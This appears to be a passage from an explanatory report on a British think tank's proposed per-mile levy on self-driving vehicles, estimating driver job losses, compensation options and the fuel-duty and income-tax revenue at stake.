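# The Centre for British Progress proposal to tax self-driving cars

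## What was proposed, and where self-driving cars stand in Britain

In September 2026 the Centre for British Progress, a London think tank, proposed that the United Kingdom charge self-driving vehicles by the mile. These vehicles drive themselves without a human having to watch the road or be ready to steer at every moment. (The terms "autonomous vehicle", "automated vehicle" and "driverless car" mean roughly the same thing.) The Centre's reasons were that professional drivers may lose work, the state may lose tax revenue, and self-driving vehicles may add to traffic.

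Britain has very few self-driving cars so far. Three groups of companies want to carry passengers in London, and one already does, with a human aboard to supervise the car. The law that will govern the industry takes full effect only in the second half of 2027. The Centre is deliberately proposing the tax this early because it expects political resistance to grow once self-driving cars are common.

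### The levy

Anya Martin wrote the paper behind the proposal. O'Malley (2026) interviewed Martin about it on 28 September in *Progress has winners and losers*, an episode of the podcast YIMBY Pod. In the episode notes' link, the paper's title is cut off at *Self-driving growth: securing local benefit from au…*, which presumably ends in "autonomous vehicles".

The figures for the proposed charge ("the levy") come from the press. Andersen (2026), in *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* ("Should AI be taxed when it replaces people?"), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, gives a rate of about 88 pence per mile and revenue of about £47 billion a year by 2050. At that rate, the levy on a five-mile trip would be £4.40. Andersen does not explain how either figure was calculated, or say whether 88 pence is a flat rate or an average over busy and quiet roads, which would matter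 a good deal to people who live in villages.

The Centre set the rate to match the cost of the congestion that self-driving vehicles could cause. Economists call this the marginal congestion cost, which is the delay that one more vehicle-mile imposes on other road users, valued in money. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one extra car on a busy mile of road delays 100 other people by three seconds each, or five minutes in total. If people's time is worth £12 an hour, that extra mile costs everyone else £1, and the people in the extra car pay none of it. A charge of £1 a mile makes them pay that cost, and some of them will then decide that the trip is not worth making. On an empty road, the congestion cost is close to zero.

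According to Andersen, the Centre is concerned that self-driving vehicles will increase total car traffic, adding to the congestion that human drivers already cause. This could happen for two reasons. A robotaxi, a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers, has no driver to pay, so its operator can charge less, and people travel more when travel is cheap. It also drives empty miles, the miles with no passenger in the car, on the way to the next pick-up or while it waits for one. Taxis with drivers do this too, but the cost of a driver's time limits how long they circle.

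The people whose work is at risk are mostly taxi and private hire drivers, whom British law licenses differently. Taxi drivers may pick up passengers who hail them in the street, but private hire drivers may carry only passengers who have booked beforehand, including through an app such as Uber. The Centre warns that much of the work of both groups could disappear in time as robotaxis spread.

The revenue argument for the Centre's levy has more to do with the switch to electric cars than with self-driving. Drivers of petrol and diesel cars pay fuel duty, a tax on each litre, and drivers of electric cars do not, so the state's income from it shrinks as electric cars replace the others. The Centre offers its levy as a new source of revenue. The government already has a partial solution of its own. *Government confirms it will introduce per mile electric vehicle levy from 2028* (BusinessGreen,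 2026) reports that ministers confirmed plans in July 2026 for an electric vehicle excise duty (eVED), a per-mile tax on electric cars. The two charges are easy to confuse because both are per-mile and newspapers call both of them levies, but eVED would apply to electric cars and the Centre's levy to driverless ones.

The Centre's levy would be charged by the mile, which also separates it from the better-known idea of a robot tax. Andersen recalls that Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, argued for a robot tax in 2017, and in August 2026 Gates again proposed taxing companies that replace people with AI and robots. Such a tax depends on somebody having lost a job, whereas the levy, as Andersen describes it, depends on how far a vehicle drives. It would apparently apply to a self-driving car that takes its owner to the office as well as to a robotaxi that takes business from a human driver.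 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, has objected that a special tax would penalise one of the country's most promising industries.

### The Centre for British Progress

The Centre for British Progress describes itself in its newsletter, *The Progress Post*, as non-partisan and as having evolved from UK Day One, an earlier policy initiative. According to a copy of its entry in the charity register, it was registered as a charity on 12 September 2025, almost exactly a year before the levy made the news. Its legal objects are to advance education on public policy, "including the economy, science, technology, and innovation", in a non-partisan manner. It has three trustees: John Richard Myers, who chairs the board, Ronit Kanwar and Thomas Scott Milton. The entry doesn't list funders, so it doesn't show whether any firm with a stake in self-driving cars, or in keeping them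 off the road, supports the Centre's work.

Julia Willemyns and David Lawrence, the Centre's co-founders, launched it with *Rediscovering British Progress*, a long essay on why the British economy has stalled, which they republished on the first anniversary. They estimate that the average family has 19 per cent less than it would have had if growth had kept to its pre-2008 path, a gap of just under £7,000 per household. They blame much of this on caution. They argue that British companies invest less than comparable firms abroad, that many are slow to take up new technology, and that regulators have worried too much about firms getting big. They want a country that adopts "better methods" quickly.

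The levy, then, does not come from people who want fewer machines. Willemyns and Lawrence call redistribution "an essential lever of politics", but they argue that a country can only share out what growth has first produced. An early proposal to tax a new technology, partly on behalf of the people it displaces, is compatible with that view, though a reader of the essay might not expect it.

The Centre also published *Results from the UK growth survey 2026* that month. Lawrence, Serôdio and Stubbs (2026) had asked more than 100 economists and policy experts what the government should do for growth. Respondents repeatedly named physical things that Britain fails to build, above all housing, transport and energy infrastructure. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that the Chancellor had less room in the budget than his predecessor and faced record borrowing costs and a likely rise in interest rates.

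### The Automated Vehicles Act and the permits that come first

The main legislation, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, became law on 20 May that year (Economics Observatory, *What might be the economic implications of autonomous vehicles*). Most of the regulatory system it calls for did not exist then, and the government has been building it since.

The Act provides a way to authorise self-driving systems and sets out who is responsible while such a system is in control. When an authorised system is engaged, the person behind the wheel becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the driving itself, such as speeding or passing a red light. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure that passengers wear seatbelts.

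Some vehicles, such as robotaxis carrying only passengers, will have no such person in them. The legal term for this is "no user in charge", and a company that runs such a service will need an operator's licence.

Ministers still have to fill in the details through secondary legislation (regulations made under an Act). *Early-stage CAV opportunities within UK heavy road freight* (Connected Places Catapult, 2026) lists what those regulations must cover if driverless lorries are to be practical: how systems are authorised, how operators are licensed, how regulators monitor vehicles in use, what happens after an incident, and who may see the data. None of these topics is specific to lorries. The government plans to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, according to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), a commentary for the news site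 OnLondon.

In the summer of 2025 the government announced a scheme of automated passenger services permits that would let companies run commercial pilots before the full law took effect. The permits cover ride-hailing, shuttles and buses, and pilots were to begin in spring 2026. *Broad backing for self-driving cars is vital* (Hawes, 2025) welcomed the faster timetable. Mike Hawes heads the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the car industry's trade body, and could be expected to support the scheme.

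A company that wants to run robotaxis in London applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, the government body best known for driving tests. The national government grants the permit, monitors the service's performance and takes any enforcement action. Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, decides whether to consent only once, at the start.

No driverless service launched in spring 2026. Wright notes that robotaxis should already have been operating in London under the faster timetable, and that none of the three prospective operators had formally applied by 15 October 2026. That was about half a year after the permit scheme was originally due to open.

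Politics may be part of the explanation. Keir Starmer's government was keen on robotaxis, but Andy Burnham's team, which has since replaced it, seemed to Wright to be uneasy about the pace. Concern about drivers' jobs is one reason. O'Malley (2026), in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, traces reports of that scepticism back to early July, two months before the Centre's proposal became news.

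London's elected politicians have been even less enthusiastic. On 12 October the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, published its Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). According to Wright, the committee had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that the city should welcome robotaxis. It doubted that safety claims based on American experience would hold on London's more complex streets, and it wanted operators to be required to monitor the miles their cars drive without passengers. A YouGov survey for the committee found that 42 per cent of Londoners opposed the introduction of robotaxis and 29 per cent supported it. The main worries were safety and technical failure rather than jobs or traffic.

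### Who is on the road

Wayve is furthest along in carrying passengers. Wilson (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*, reported on 4 September that Wayve and Uber had launched a supervised service in London, in which a safety driver rides in the car, ready to take over. O'Malley recounts that on the day the service began, the GMB union called for a slower rollout to leave time to plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers.

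A car whose safety driver must watch the road is not a self-driving vehicle in the sense defined above, so a service that uses such cars is not yet a robotaxi service, even if it is advertised as one. That would explain how Wayve could carry passengers in September when it had still not applied for a permit in mid-October. Nobody has lost a driving job to this service, because each car has a paid safety driver.

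Besides earning fares, Wayve wants to license its software to carmakers, who would build it into vehicles they sell worldwide. O'Malley suggests in *Britain might actually win the self-driving car war* that the fees could come to thousands of pounds per vehicle, and that the tax on a large British technology company would go to the British Exchequer rather than to California. This is still a hope, as Wayve has yet to run a driverless service in Britain, but it helps to explain why ministers have treated the firm as more than a taxi company.

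Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was testing more than 100 cars in London by about the middle of 2026, according to PHTM, a magazine for the taxi and private hire trade. In September Waymo published its vision for the city, in which, Wright reports, it said it was ready to work with London "to earn its consent".

The last of the three is Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American ride-hailing company Lyft. Its cars and software come from Baidu, a Chinese technology company. Lyft and Baidu had announced a partnership to bring the service to the UK and Germany by 2026, according to a headline in TaxiPoint, a news site for taxi drivers. Baidu was testing in London by October, but O'Malley says it was not yet taking passengers.

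A tax on self-driving could also reach vehicles other than robotaxis. PHTM counts 68 self-driving trucks at the Port of Felixstowe, along with delivery robots in Barnsley. O'Malley says that thousands of privately owned Teslas in Britain already have the necessary technology and need only regulatory approval to use what Tesla calls "full self-driving". These cars would be self-driving in the sense used here only if regulators did not require the owner to keep watching the road. Such a decision could add more self-driving vehicles to British roads in a day than the London pilots would in a year.

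The government declines to predict how quickly the use of self-driving cars will grow. TaxiPoint's *'HIGHLY UNCERTAIN'* reported that in September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Mayer asked what proportion of vehicle miles ministers expected to be autonomous by 2035. Justin Madders, a transport minister, replied that uptake was highly uncertain and gave no figure. The Centre's £47 billion figure is for 2050, fifteen years after the date Mayer asked about.

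## Estimating how many drivers would lose work, and what would help them

Nobody knows how many drivers robotaxis will put out of work, partly because ministers will not forecast how quickly the vehicles will spread, but a rough estimate is possible. The calculation starts with the number of licensed drivers and converts it into full-time jobs. The next step is to guess how much of that work robotaxis could take, and by when. The last is to subtract the new jobs robotaxis create and the drivers who would have left the trade anyway. Most figures in the public debate come from the first step alone.

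### How many drivers there are

Andersen says England has about 417,000 taxi and private hire drivers, about 121,000 of them in London. The London figure looks right. The London Assembly Transport Committee put the number of private hire drivers in London at 106,468 in 2024/25, and The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) mentions nearly 15,000 drivers of black cabs, the traditional London taxis. The total is just over 121,000.

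The national figure is harder to match. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026), published in May, gives a figure of "over 380,000" licensed drivers, roughly a tenth fewer, citing a newspaper article. The trade has been growing, so the two counts may differ because they come from different years. In London the number of private hire drivers rose by 62 per cent between 2013/14 and 2024/25, or about 4.5 per cent a year.

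The GMB union uses a different number. According to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026), delegates at the union's June conference heard that self-driving vehicles put the jobs of more than 300,000 private hire drivers at risk. The article does not explain where the number comes from, but it looks like a count of everyone in Britain who drives private hire cars. If so, it is the number of drivers who could be affected, rather than an estimate of how many would lose their work.

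Another union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, has warned of a smaller loss. Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* refers to "tens of thousands of jobs lost". The two unions may not disagree, since 300,000 people could be at risk even if only 50,000 lost their jobs. The newspaper article that the committee used for its count of drivers has a headline about a million job losses, which is more than twice the number of taxi and private hire drivers in England. That figure could be right only if it included drivers of other vehicles, such as lorries and vans.

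### From licences to lost work

Licences can't be counted as full-time jobs because drivers' hours vary widely. Some drivers work 50 hours a week, some drive only on Saturday nights, and some renew a licence they hardly use. If the average licence-holder in London works 60 per cent of a full-time week, the capital's 121,000 licences would amount to 72,600 full-time jobs. The 60 per cent is an assumption, but booking apps record how long each driver is logged in, and that data could provide a real figure.

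The best evidence on how many trips robotaxis could take comes from the United States. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee, Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week this spring with just over 3,000 vehicles, and its weekly trips had grown tenfold in two years. Unofficial estimates from 2025 put its share of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco at around a quarter, more than Lyft's.

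Drivers in San Francisco have not necessarily lost a quarter of their work, because the total number of trips may have grown. Suppose people in a city take 100 ride-hailing trips an hour, all with human drivers, and robotaxis then win a quarter of the market. If the total stays at 100, human drivers are left with 75 trips. If cheaper or more pleasant rides raise the total to 120, human drivers have 90, a loss of 10 per cent. If the total reaches 133, they still have about 100 trips, as many as before.

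Some growth of this kind is likely, since robotaxis have no driver to pay. O'Malley expects them to fill gaps in outer London, where public transport is limited and many people own cars. When a robotaxi replaces a trip in someone's own car, it takes no work from a paid driver.

Waymo's American figures come to about 167 rides per vehicle per week, or 24 a day. A full-time driver who carries 15 fares a day, five days a week, provides 75 rides. On these numbers, one robotaxi does the work of slightly more than two drivers. Waymo's 100 or so cars in London could do the work of about 220 drivers if all of them carried passengers at the American rate.

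The table below combines these steps for London. The number of licences and the rides per robotaxi come from the sources above. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis' share of all taxi, private hire and robotaxi trips | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Growth in the total number of trips | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Full-time driving jobs lost | 4,000 | 12,700 | 34,800 |
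| Robotaxis needed | 3,400 | 9,000 | 25,500 |
| New jobs, at one for every five robotaxis | 700 | 1,800 | 5,100 |
| Jobs lost after subtracting the new ones | 3,300 | 10,900 | 29,700 |

In the middle case, Londoners would take 110 trips for every 100 they took before. Human drivers would provide three quarters of those, or 82.5, so they would lose 17.5 per cent of their work, equal to 12,700 of the 72,600 full-time jobs. The new jobs would be in cleaning, charging and repairing the cars, or helping remotely when the cars get stuck.

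If the whole of England followed London's middle case, about 44,000 full-time driving jobs would be lost, before counting new ones. This is consistent with the App Drivers and Couriers Union's figure of "tens of thousands". The fast case would eliminate about 120,000. Losses would reach 300,000 only if robotaxis took nearly all the work in nearly every town, including places where no operator has shown interest.

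Some of the work will also be hard to automate. Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly Transport Committee, notes in her foreword to its October report that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and that operators plan to run them with nobody on board to help older or disabled passengers. People who need help getting into a car will still need a driver until operators solve that problem. This gives taxi drivers in particular some protection, because every London taxi can carry a wheelchair.

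### How quickly the work could go

Some drivers leave the trade every year, with or without robotaxis. If 5 per cent left each year and nobody replaced them, London would lose the equivalent of 16,400 full-time drivers in five years. That is more than the 10,900 jobs lost in the middle case, so if those losses took five years, nobody would have to be forced out. If the fast case took the same time, about 13,300 full-time drivers would be forced out.

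However, new drivers keep joining. Someone who borrows money for a car in 2027 to start driving for Uber could still be repaying the loan when the work runs out. Clearly warning applicants of this risk would cost almost nothing and might prevent more hardship than some of the schemes discussed below.

London's taxi drivers have already faced a similar change. In 2015/16 the number of private hire drivers in the capital rose by 22,744, nearly the total number of taxi drivers at the time. There are now nearly 15,000 taxi drivers, so their number has fallen by at least a third in about ten years. The London Assembly Transport Committee attributed the decline to app-based operators and to transport policy that was slow to respond. The fall works out at about 4 per cent a year, slow enough that retirement and a shortage of recruits could account for much of it. But the apps moved work from taxi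 drivers to private hire drivers, and the total number of drivers rose, whereas robotaxis would reduce the work for both groups.

Robotaxis could spread faster than that. The middle case requires 9,000 vehicles in London alone, about three times as many as Waymo had in the whole of the United States this spring. But Waymo's trips have grown tenfold in two years, and a London fleet that started with 100 cars and grew at the same rate would pass 9,000 in about four years.

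Politicians may prevent this. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reports that the Assembly committee wants local authorities to be able to cap the number of robotaxis on their roads. *Town Halls v City Hall over the 'Tourist Tax'* (Wright, 2026) reports that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, is lobbying for Transport for London to have that power and has said that he does not want "a big bang without proper regulation in place". Whoever set the cap would decide each year how quickly drivers lost work. For now the numbers are tiny. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee, Transport for London has approved the Uber and Wayve service as a one-year trial with up to 15 vehicles, each with a licensed private hire driver at the wheel.

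### Lower earnings instead of lost jobs

Most taxi and private hire drivers work for themselves, so no manager would dismiss them if demand fell. The calculation so far has treated lost work as lost jobs, but the loss might instead be spread across all drivers. If passengers make 17.5 per cent fewer trips with human drivers, each driver waits longer between fares. All 121,000 licence-holders in London might lose about a sixth of their work, and the official number of drivers might hardly change for a year or two. The drivers who then gave up would be those with the highest costs or the best alternatives.

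GMB's delegates asked for a law to protect drivers from lower earnings as well as job losses.

Counting licences is a poor way to find out how robotaxis have affected drivers in American cities. Waymo's ride numbers and its share of the San Francisco market don't show what happened to drivers' pay either. A useful study would track drivers' hours and their hourly earnings, after fuel and other costs, from before the robotaxis arrived until well afterwards, and do the same in a similar city without them. Suppose hourly earnings fell by 10 per cent in the first city and by 4 per cent in the second. The robotaxis would be responsible for about 6 percentage points of the fall, because the second city gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. Uber and Lyft have the data to do this, and British ministers could require the London operators and apps to share theirs before the pilots begin,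 after which it will be too late to measure a proper starting point.

### The jobs that the industry expects to create

The industry's forecasts are about high-tech jobs rather than driving jobs. Moran (2026), in *Autonomous vehicle deployment could boost UK economy, says US trade group*, reports a forecast that self-driving vehicles could support 52,000 high-tech jobs in Britain by 2050 and bring economic benefits of £4.5 billion. The consultancies Steer and Fourth Economy produced it for the Chamber of Progress, which Moran describes as an American trade group representing technology companies on issues including self-driving cars.

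The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, has used another figure, 38,000 new jobs by the mid-2030s. Wolmar complains that she never explained how the jobs would be created, and traces the number to "some hapless consultancy report". Wolmar is hardly neutral either, having written a book about driverless cars subtitled *On a road to nowhere*. Wayve also expects its technology to create skilled jobs, though Andersen gives no number.

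The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders estimates a much larger economic benefit, £66 billion by 2040. Its estimate covers a national rollout of all kinds of self-driving vehicles, whereas the Chamber of Progress study looked at ride-hailing. Neither estimate covers what would happen to drivers.

The forecast could be right even though a trade group paid for it. But even if all 52,000 jobs appear, they will be limited help to the people who now drive for a living. There are eight times as many drivers in England. Some of the jobs would go to people who would otherwise have had good jobs at other technology companies, so total employment would rise by less than 52,000. Many of the jobs may also come long after the losses. A private hire driver who runs out of work in 2032 at the age of 50 will be 68 in 2050, and is unlikely to have become a software engineer in the meantime. The depot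 jobs are closer to what drivers could do, but there would be few of them, because the appeal of robotaxis is that they need less labour.

### Who the drivers are, and what the Assembly wants for them

The Irish Times expects robotaxis to hurt immigrants most, and says taxi driving has benefits that passengers may not notice. Drivers can choose their hours, which suits people with children or a second job, and they don't need a British degree or a long employment history. Taxi driving can be the best-paid work available to people whose foreign qualifications British employers don't value much.

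The obvious alternatives for drivers who lose work are driving vans, lorries and buses, but companies are trying to automate those jobs too. London taxi drivers also spend years learning the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge, and no other employer will pay them for what they learned. Many taxi and private hire drivers also owe money on a car they bought for work.

Drivers have little protection if the work disappears, because only employees are entitled to statutory redundancy pay and most drivers are not employees. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", an intermediate category in British law. That gave them the minimum wage and holiday pay, but not redundancy pay.

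The London Assembly Transport Committee took evidence from drivers' representatives and operators. Russell writes that private hire drivers told the committee they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". Russell says Transport for London should seek a fair transition and funding for the sector. GMB London, in *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, welcomed the committee's call for a "just transition plan", a phrase unions use for helping workers through an economic change they did not choose. GMB wants the plan to include retraining and redeployment, and wants work on it to start before any robotaxis begin operating.

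It is unclear who would pay for such a plan. Transport for London might have asked robotaxi companies to contribute in return for permission to operate, but it does not issue the permits. Wright reports that its strategy director told the committee it had no formal role in which it "could put conditions on a permit". It could still try to bargain before giving its consent, but it would lose that leverage once it consented, before any loss of work had occurred.

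### What the money could buy

GMB's conference proposed a fund for workers displaced by self-driving technology, paid for by a levy on the technology's operators. This resembles the Centre's levy, except that GMB has already decided who would get the money. Such a fund could be spent in several ways, which would suit different drivers.

Cash is the simplest form of help. A payment of £10,000 to every licensed driver in London would cost £1.2 billion, and the same payment for each of the 10,900 full-time jobs lost in the middle case would cost £109 million. The cheaper version would be difficult to run because the losses would be spread across all drivers and nobody could identify which jobs had gone, while the more expensive one would pay even people who drive once a month. A sensible compromise would be to pay drivers in proportion to what they earned from driving over, say, the three years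 before the government announced the scheme. If later earnings counted, people would take out licences in order to claim.

Income support would temporarily top up drivers' earnings if their earnings fell well below their earlier level. This suits a trade in which people lose work gradually. The British government did something similar during the pandemic, when it paid self-employed people grants based on the profits in their past tax returns. That scheme lasted only a year and a half, however, and the cause of the losses was obvious. A driver's income can also fall because of illness, a new rival or a decision to work less, and officials would struggle to tell these apart from the effect of robotaxis. Top-ups might also encourage drivers to stay in a shrinking trade.

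GMB asks for retraining, which makes most sense for younger drivers because they have decades of work ahead of them, while a 62-year-old might reasonably prefer a cash payment. Self-employed drivers earn nothing while they train, so a free course is of little use to them without money to live on. The course also has to lead to a job nearby.

Australia has tried licence buy-backs, in which the state pays people to hand in their licences. Sydney's taxi licences had been scarce and tradable, and some owners had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for one. The licences lost much of their value when the state of New South Wales legalised services such as Uber. In February 2018 the state began to charge one Australian dollar, plus sales tax, on each taxi and ride-hailing trip to help fund an assistance package of A$250 million for the taxi industry. Owners at first received A$20,000 per licence,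 for two licences at most. They protested for years that this was far too little, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay a further A$150,000 for each Sydney licence.

New South Wales shows that a small charge on each trip can raise a lot of money for people who lose out from a new technology, and that passengers will tolerate it. It also shows that a government that starts with a low offer may later have to make a much larger one. But the payments were for the loss of an asset, the taxi licence. Many Sydney taxi drivers didn't own a licence and rented their taxis by the shift from someone who did.

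In Britain, a buy-back would miss even more of the people who need help. A private hire driver's licence is personal and cannot be sold, and London does not limit the number of taxis, so it has no scarce licences to buy back. Some councils elsewhere in England do limit taxi numbers, and a taxi's licence plate there can be worth a good deal. The owners of these plates would have a claim like that of the Sydney owners, but they are a small part of the trade. Payments linked to past earnings would make more sense for most British drivers, with retraining for those who want it.

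The Centre's levy could fund this if robotaxis did well. At 88 pence a mile, a robotaxi that made 24 five-mile trips a day would owe about £106 a day, or £38,500 a year, ignoring the miles it drives empty. That would cover one £10,000 grant in a little over three months and two in just over six months, which is roughly one grant for each driver whose work it does. This assumes that passengers would accept the higher fares. If they didn't, the levy would raise less, but drivers would also lose less work.

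### Where the Centre's revenue would go

By 2050 the levy would raise far more than drivers could need, so most of the revenue would have to go elsewhere. The Centre's projected £47 billion a year, divided among the 417,000 drivers in England today, would give each of them about £113,000 a year, and many of them will have retired by then. Andersen reports that public finances are an important part of the case for the levy, which suggests that much of the money would replace lost fuel duty. The title of Martin's paper, which includes the phrase "securing local benefit", suggests that the Centre also wants some of the gain to stay in the places where the vehicles drive. Andersen doesn't say how the revenue would be split between drivers, local areas and the Treasury.

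That division would matter more to drivers than the size of the levy, as the current argument over England's planned tourist tax shows. This charge on overnight stays could raise at least £350 million a year in London. Wright says it originally looked like a levy whose benefits local businesses would see outside their front doors. Parliament has not yet passed the law, but there are already competing claims on the money. Hotels still want it spent on attracting visitors, museums want at least half for free entry, and the London boroughs want half for themselves. The Chancellor has since said it could help pay for big local infrastructure such as an extension of the Bakerloo line, and the mayor will decide how to spend it.

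Drivers would face the same competition for the tax revenue from self-driving cars. They would also need help in the early years, when robotaxis are taking their work but the levy is still raising little. On the figures above, a fleet of 100 robotaxis would bring in less than £4 million a year. A government that wanted to help drivers would probably have to spend the money first and recover it from the levy later.

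## Working out which tax revenue would be lost

The Centre also wants the levy to make up for tax revenue that the state is about to lose. The public debate mixes up two losses. Fuel duty revenue falls as cars become electric, whether or not they drive themselves. Revenue from income tax and National Insurance, a second tax on earnings, falls when self-driving cars replace paid drivers. The fuel duty loss is by far the larger, but self-driving cars have little to do with it. The loss they would directly cause, in taxes on work, is fairly small.

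### How much fuel duty is at stake

Drivers pay 52.95 pence of fuel duty on each litre of petrol or diesel. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for Britain's public finances. In its guide *Fuel duties*, the OBR expected the tax to raise £835 per household in 2025-26, or 1.9 per cent of all government receipts.

The OBR's latest *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, forecasts that fuel duty will raise £24 billion in 2026-27, peak at £27 billion in 2028-29 and then fall by about £2.1 billion, to about £25 billion, by 2031-32. Its share of national income would by then have dropped from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent.

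That forecast assumes that ministers will raise the duty to 60.59 pence in July 2027, as planned, by ending a temporary 5p cut introduced in 2022 and adding an increase for inflation. Governments have put off ending the cut five times, and none has raised the duty since 2011. The OBR estimates that the freezes and the cut will have cost £139 billion by 2027-28, almost certainly far more than electric cars have cost so far in lost revenue. If ministers keep the current rate, receipts will be about £4 billion a year lower than forecast.

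Other motoring taxes fill the gap for now. Vehicle excise duty, the annual tax on owning a car, rises from £9 billion to £14 billion over the same period, including just over £2 billion from eVED, the planned per-mile tax on electric cars. With fuel duty, the total is £33 billion now and about £39 billion in 2031-32, close to 1 per cent of national income in both years. The official forecast therefore shows no shortfall in motoring taxes as a whole before 2032, provided that fuel duty does rise. The shortfall comes later, as the remaining petrol and diesel cars wear out.

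Earlier estimates of the loss were higher. In 2023 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, warned of an annual shortfall of £10 billion by the early 2030s and more than £30 billion within three decades. It expected one in six car miles to be electric by 2027 and thought receipts had probably peaked in 2019, as TransportXtra's *Urgent need to introduce road duty for EVs and local congestion charges* reports. Receipts were then about £28 billion, so a £10 billion fall would leave £18 billion, compared with the OBR's £25 billion for 2031-32. The assumed rise in the duty accounts for more than half the difference. Inflation may explain some of the rest, because the OBR's figures are not adjusted for it.

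Transport & Environment (T&E), which campaigns for cleaner transport, has published a newer estimate. *The government must reform vehicle taxation in the next budget* (Sacares, 2026) estimates that the Treasury will lose £50 billion in fuel duty by 2035, plus £8 billion in the excise duty that buyers pay in a car's first year. The £50 billion must be a running total, since fuel duty raises only £24 billion a year. Spread over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, it comes to about £5.5 billion a year.

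Nobody seriously disputes the long-run direction. In 2019 the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, expected revenue from the existing motoring taxes to all but disappear if Britain reached its target of net zero emissions by 2050. The IFS pointed out that the state also loses VAT, because households pay 5 per cent on electricity instead of the 20 per cent on petrol. (The government has since cut even that 5 per cent to zero until July 2027.)

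### Whether self-driving cars cause that loss

Suppose a private hire driver replaces a petrol car with an electric one. If the petrol car did 40 miles to the gallon, or 8.8 miles to the litre, the state loses about 6 pence of fuel duty per mile. If a robotaxi later takes over the driver's work, the state loses no further fuel duty, because the driver was no longer paying any.

The bodies that studied the shortfall recommended taxes that would apply regardless of who was driving. The Resolution Foundation proposed charging all electric cars 6 pence a mile plus VAT, which it based on what a typical driver pays in fuel duty. The IFS preferred charges that vary with congestion or, failing that, a flat tax on every kilometre driven.

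Self-driving could bring some of the loss forward, because robotaxis are usually electric and some of their passengers would otherwise have travelled by petrol car. In the middle case for London given earlier, 9,000 robotaxis each making 24 five-mile trips a day would carry passengers about 394 million miles a year. If half of those miles replaced miles in petrol cars, the Treasury would lose about £12 million a year in fuel duty. From 2028 it would recover half of that through eVED, at 3 pence a mile. The remaining £6 million is about 0.025% of the £24 billion that fuel duty raises, and it would shrink as petrol cars disappeared anyway. If self-driving cars also led people to travel more, as the Centre fears, eVED receipts would rise.

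A government short of money might still choose to tax self-driving cars because few people own one yet. But fuel duty revenue will fall at the pace of electrification, and the levy can't replace much of it until self-driving cars are common. If they spread slowly, the money will arrive too late. If they spread quickly and the full levy of 88 pence a mile applies, their passengers will pay many times what fuel duty used to cost, while someone driving an electric car themselves will pay 3 pence a mile.

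### The tax that a working driver pays

Andersen asks what happens to the tax base when an AI system replaces a driver who paid income tax and whose employer paid social contributions. In Britain, the driver usually has no employer. Even Uber drivers, who have rights as "workers", pay tax as self-employed people, so the only taxes on their work are those they pay themselves.

A driver in England with no other income might make a profit of £25,000 a year after paying for the car, fuel, insurance and the app's commission. The first £12,570 would be tax-free. On the remaining £12,430, the driver would pay 20 per cent income tax (£2,486) and 6 per cent National Insurance (£746), or about £3,230 in total. If the driver covers 25,000 miles a year, that is 13 pence a mile, roughly a seventh of the proposed levy. If all 417,000 drivers in England paid the same amount, the total would be about £1.3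 billion a year.

The rates are real, but the profit and the mileage are assumptions, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| Annual profit | Tax per driver | Per mile, at 15,000 miles | Per mile, at 25,000 miles | Per mile, at 35,000 miles | All 417,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | £630 | 4p | 3p | 2p | £0.3 billion |
| £25,000 | £3,230 | 22p | 13p | 9p | £1.3 billion |
| £35,000 | £5,830 | 39p | 23p | 17p | £2.4 billion |

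Because of the tax-free allowance, a driver who makes £25,000 pays five times as much income tax as one who makes £15,000. For part-time drivers, the tax also depends on their other income. Someone who makes £10,000 from driving and has no other income pays no income tax, but someone who makes the same amount on top of a salary may owe £2,000 on it, because the salary has used up the allowance.

The £1.3 billion is too high as an estimate of what robotaxis would cost the Treasury, because it is based on every licence-holder driving full-time and losing all their work. If the average driver works 60 per cent of a full-time week, as assumed earlier for London, the total falls to about £0.8 billion. In the earlier middle case, the loss of 44,000 full-time jobs across England would cost about £140 million a year. In the fast case, the loss of 120,000 jobs would cost about £390 million a year.

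These sums are based on some drivers stopping work altogether and the rest carrying on as before. The state would lose more tax if all drivers lost some work instead. In the middle case, human drivers lose 17.5 per cent of their trips. A driver whose profit fell by that proportion, from £25,000 to £20,625, would pay about £1,140 (35 per cent) less tax, because all of the lost income was above the tax-free allowance. Across England the cost would be about £285 million, twice as much as if the same amount of work were lost because some drivers stopped altogether.

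Benefits could cost more than the lost tax. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, pays a single adult over 25 about £5,000 a year before help with rent. Some drivers already claim it while they work.

When a privately owned self-driving car takes its owner to work, no income tax is lost, because the owner was never paid to drive. If the car is electric, self-driving doesn't reduce fuel duty either, because the owner would pay none when driving it themselves. For such cars, the levy has to be justified by congestion or by the state's general need for money.

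### VAT on fares

Outside London, a switch to robotaxis could raise more in VAT than it loses in taxes on drivers' work, because VAT depends on who legally sells the ride.

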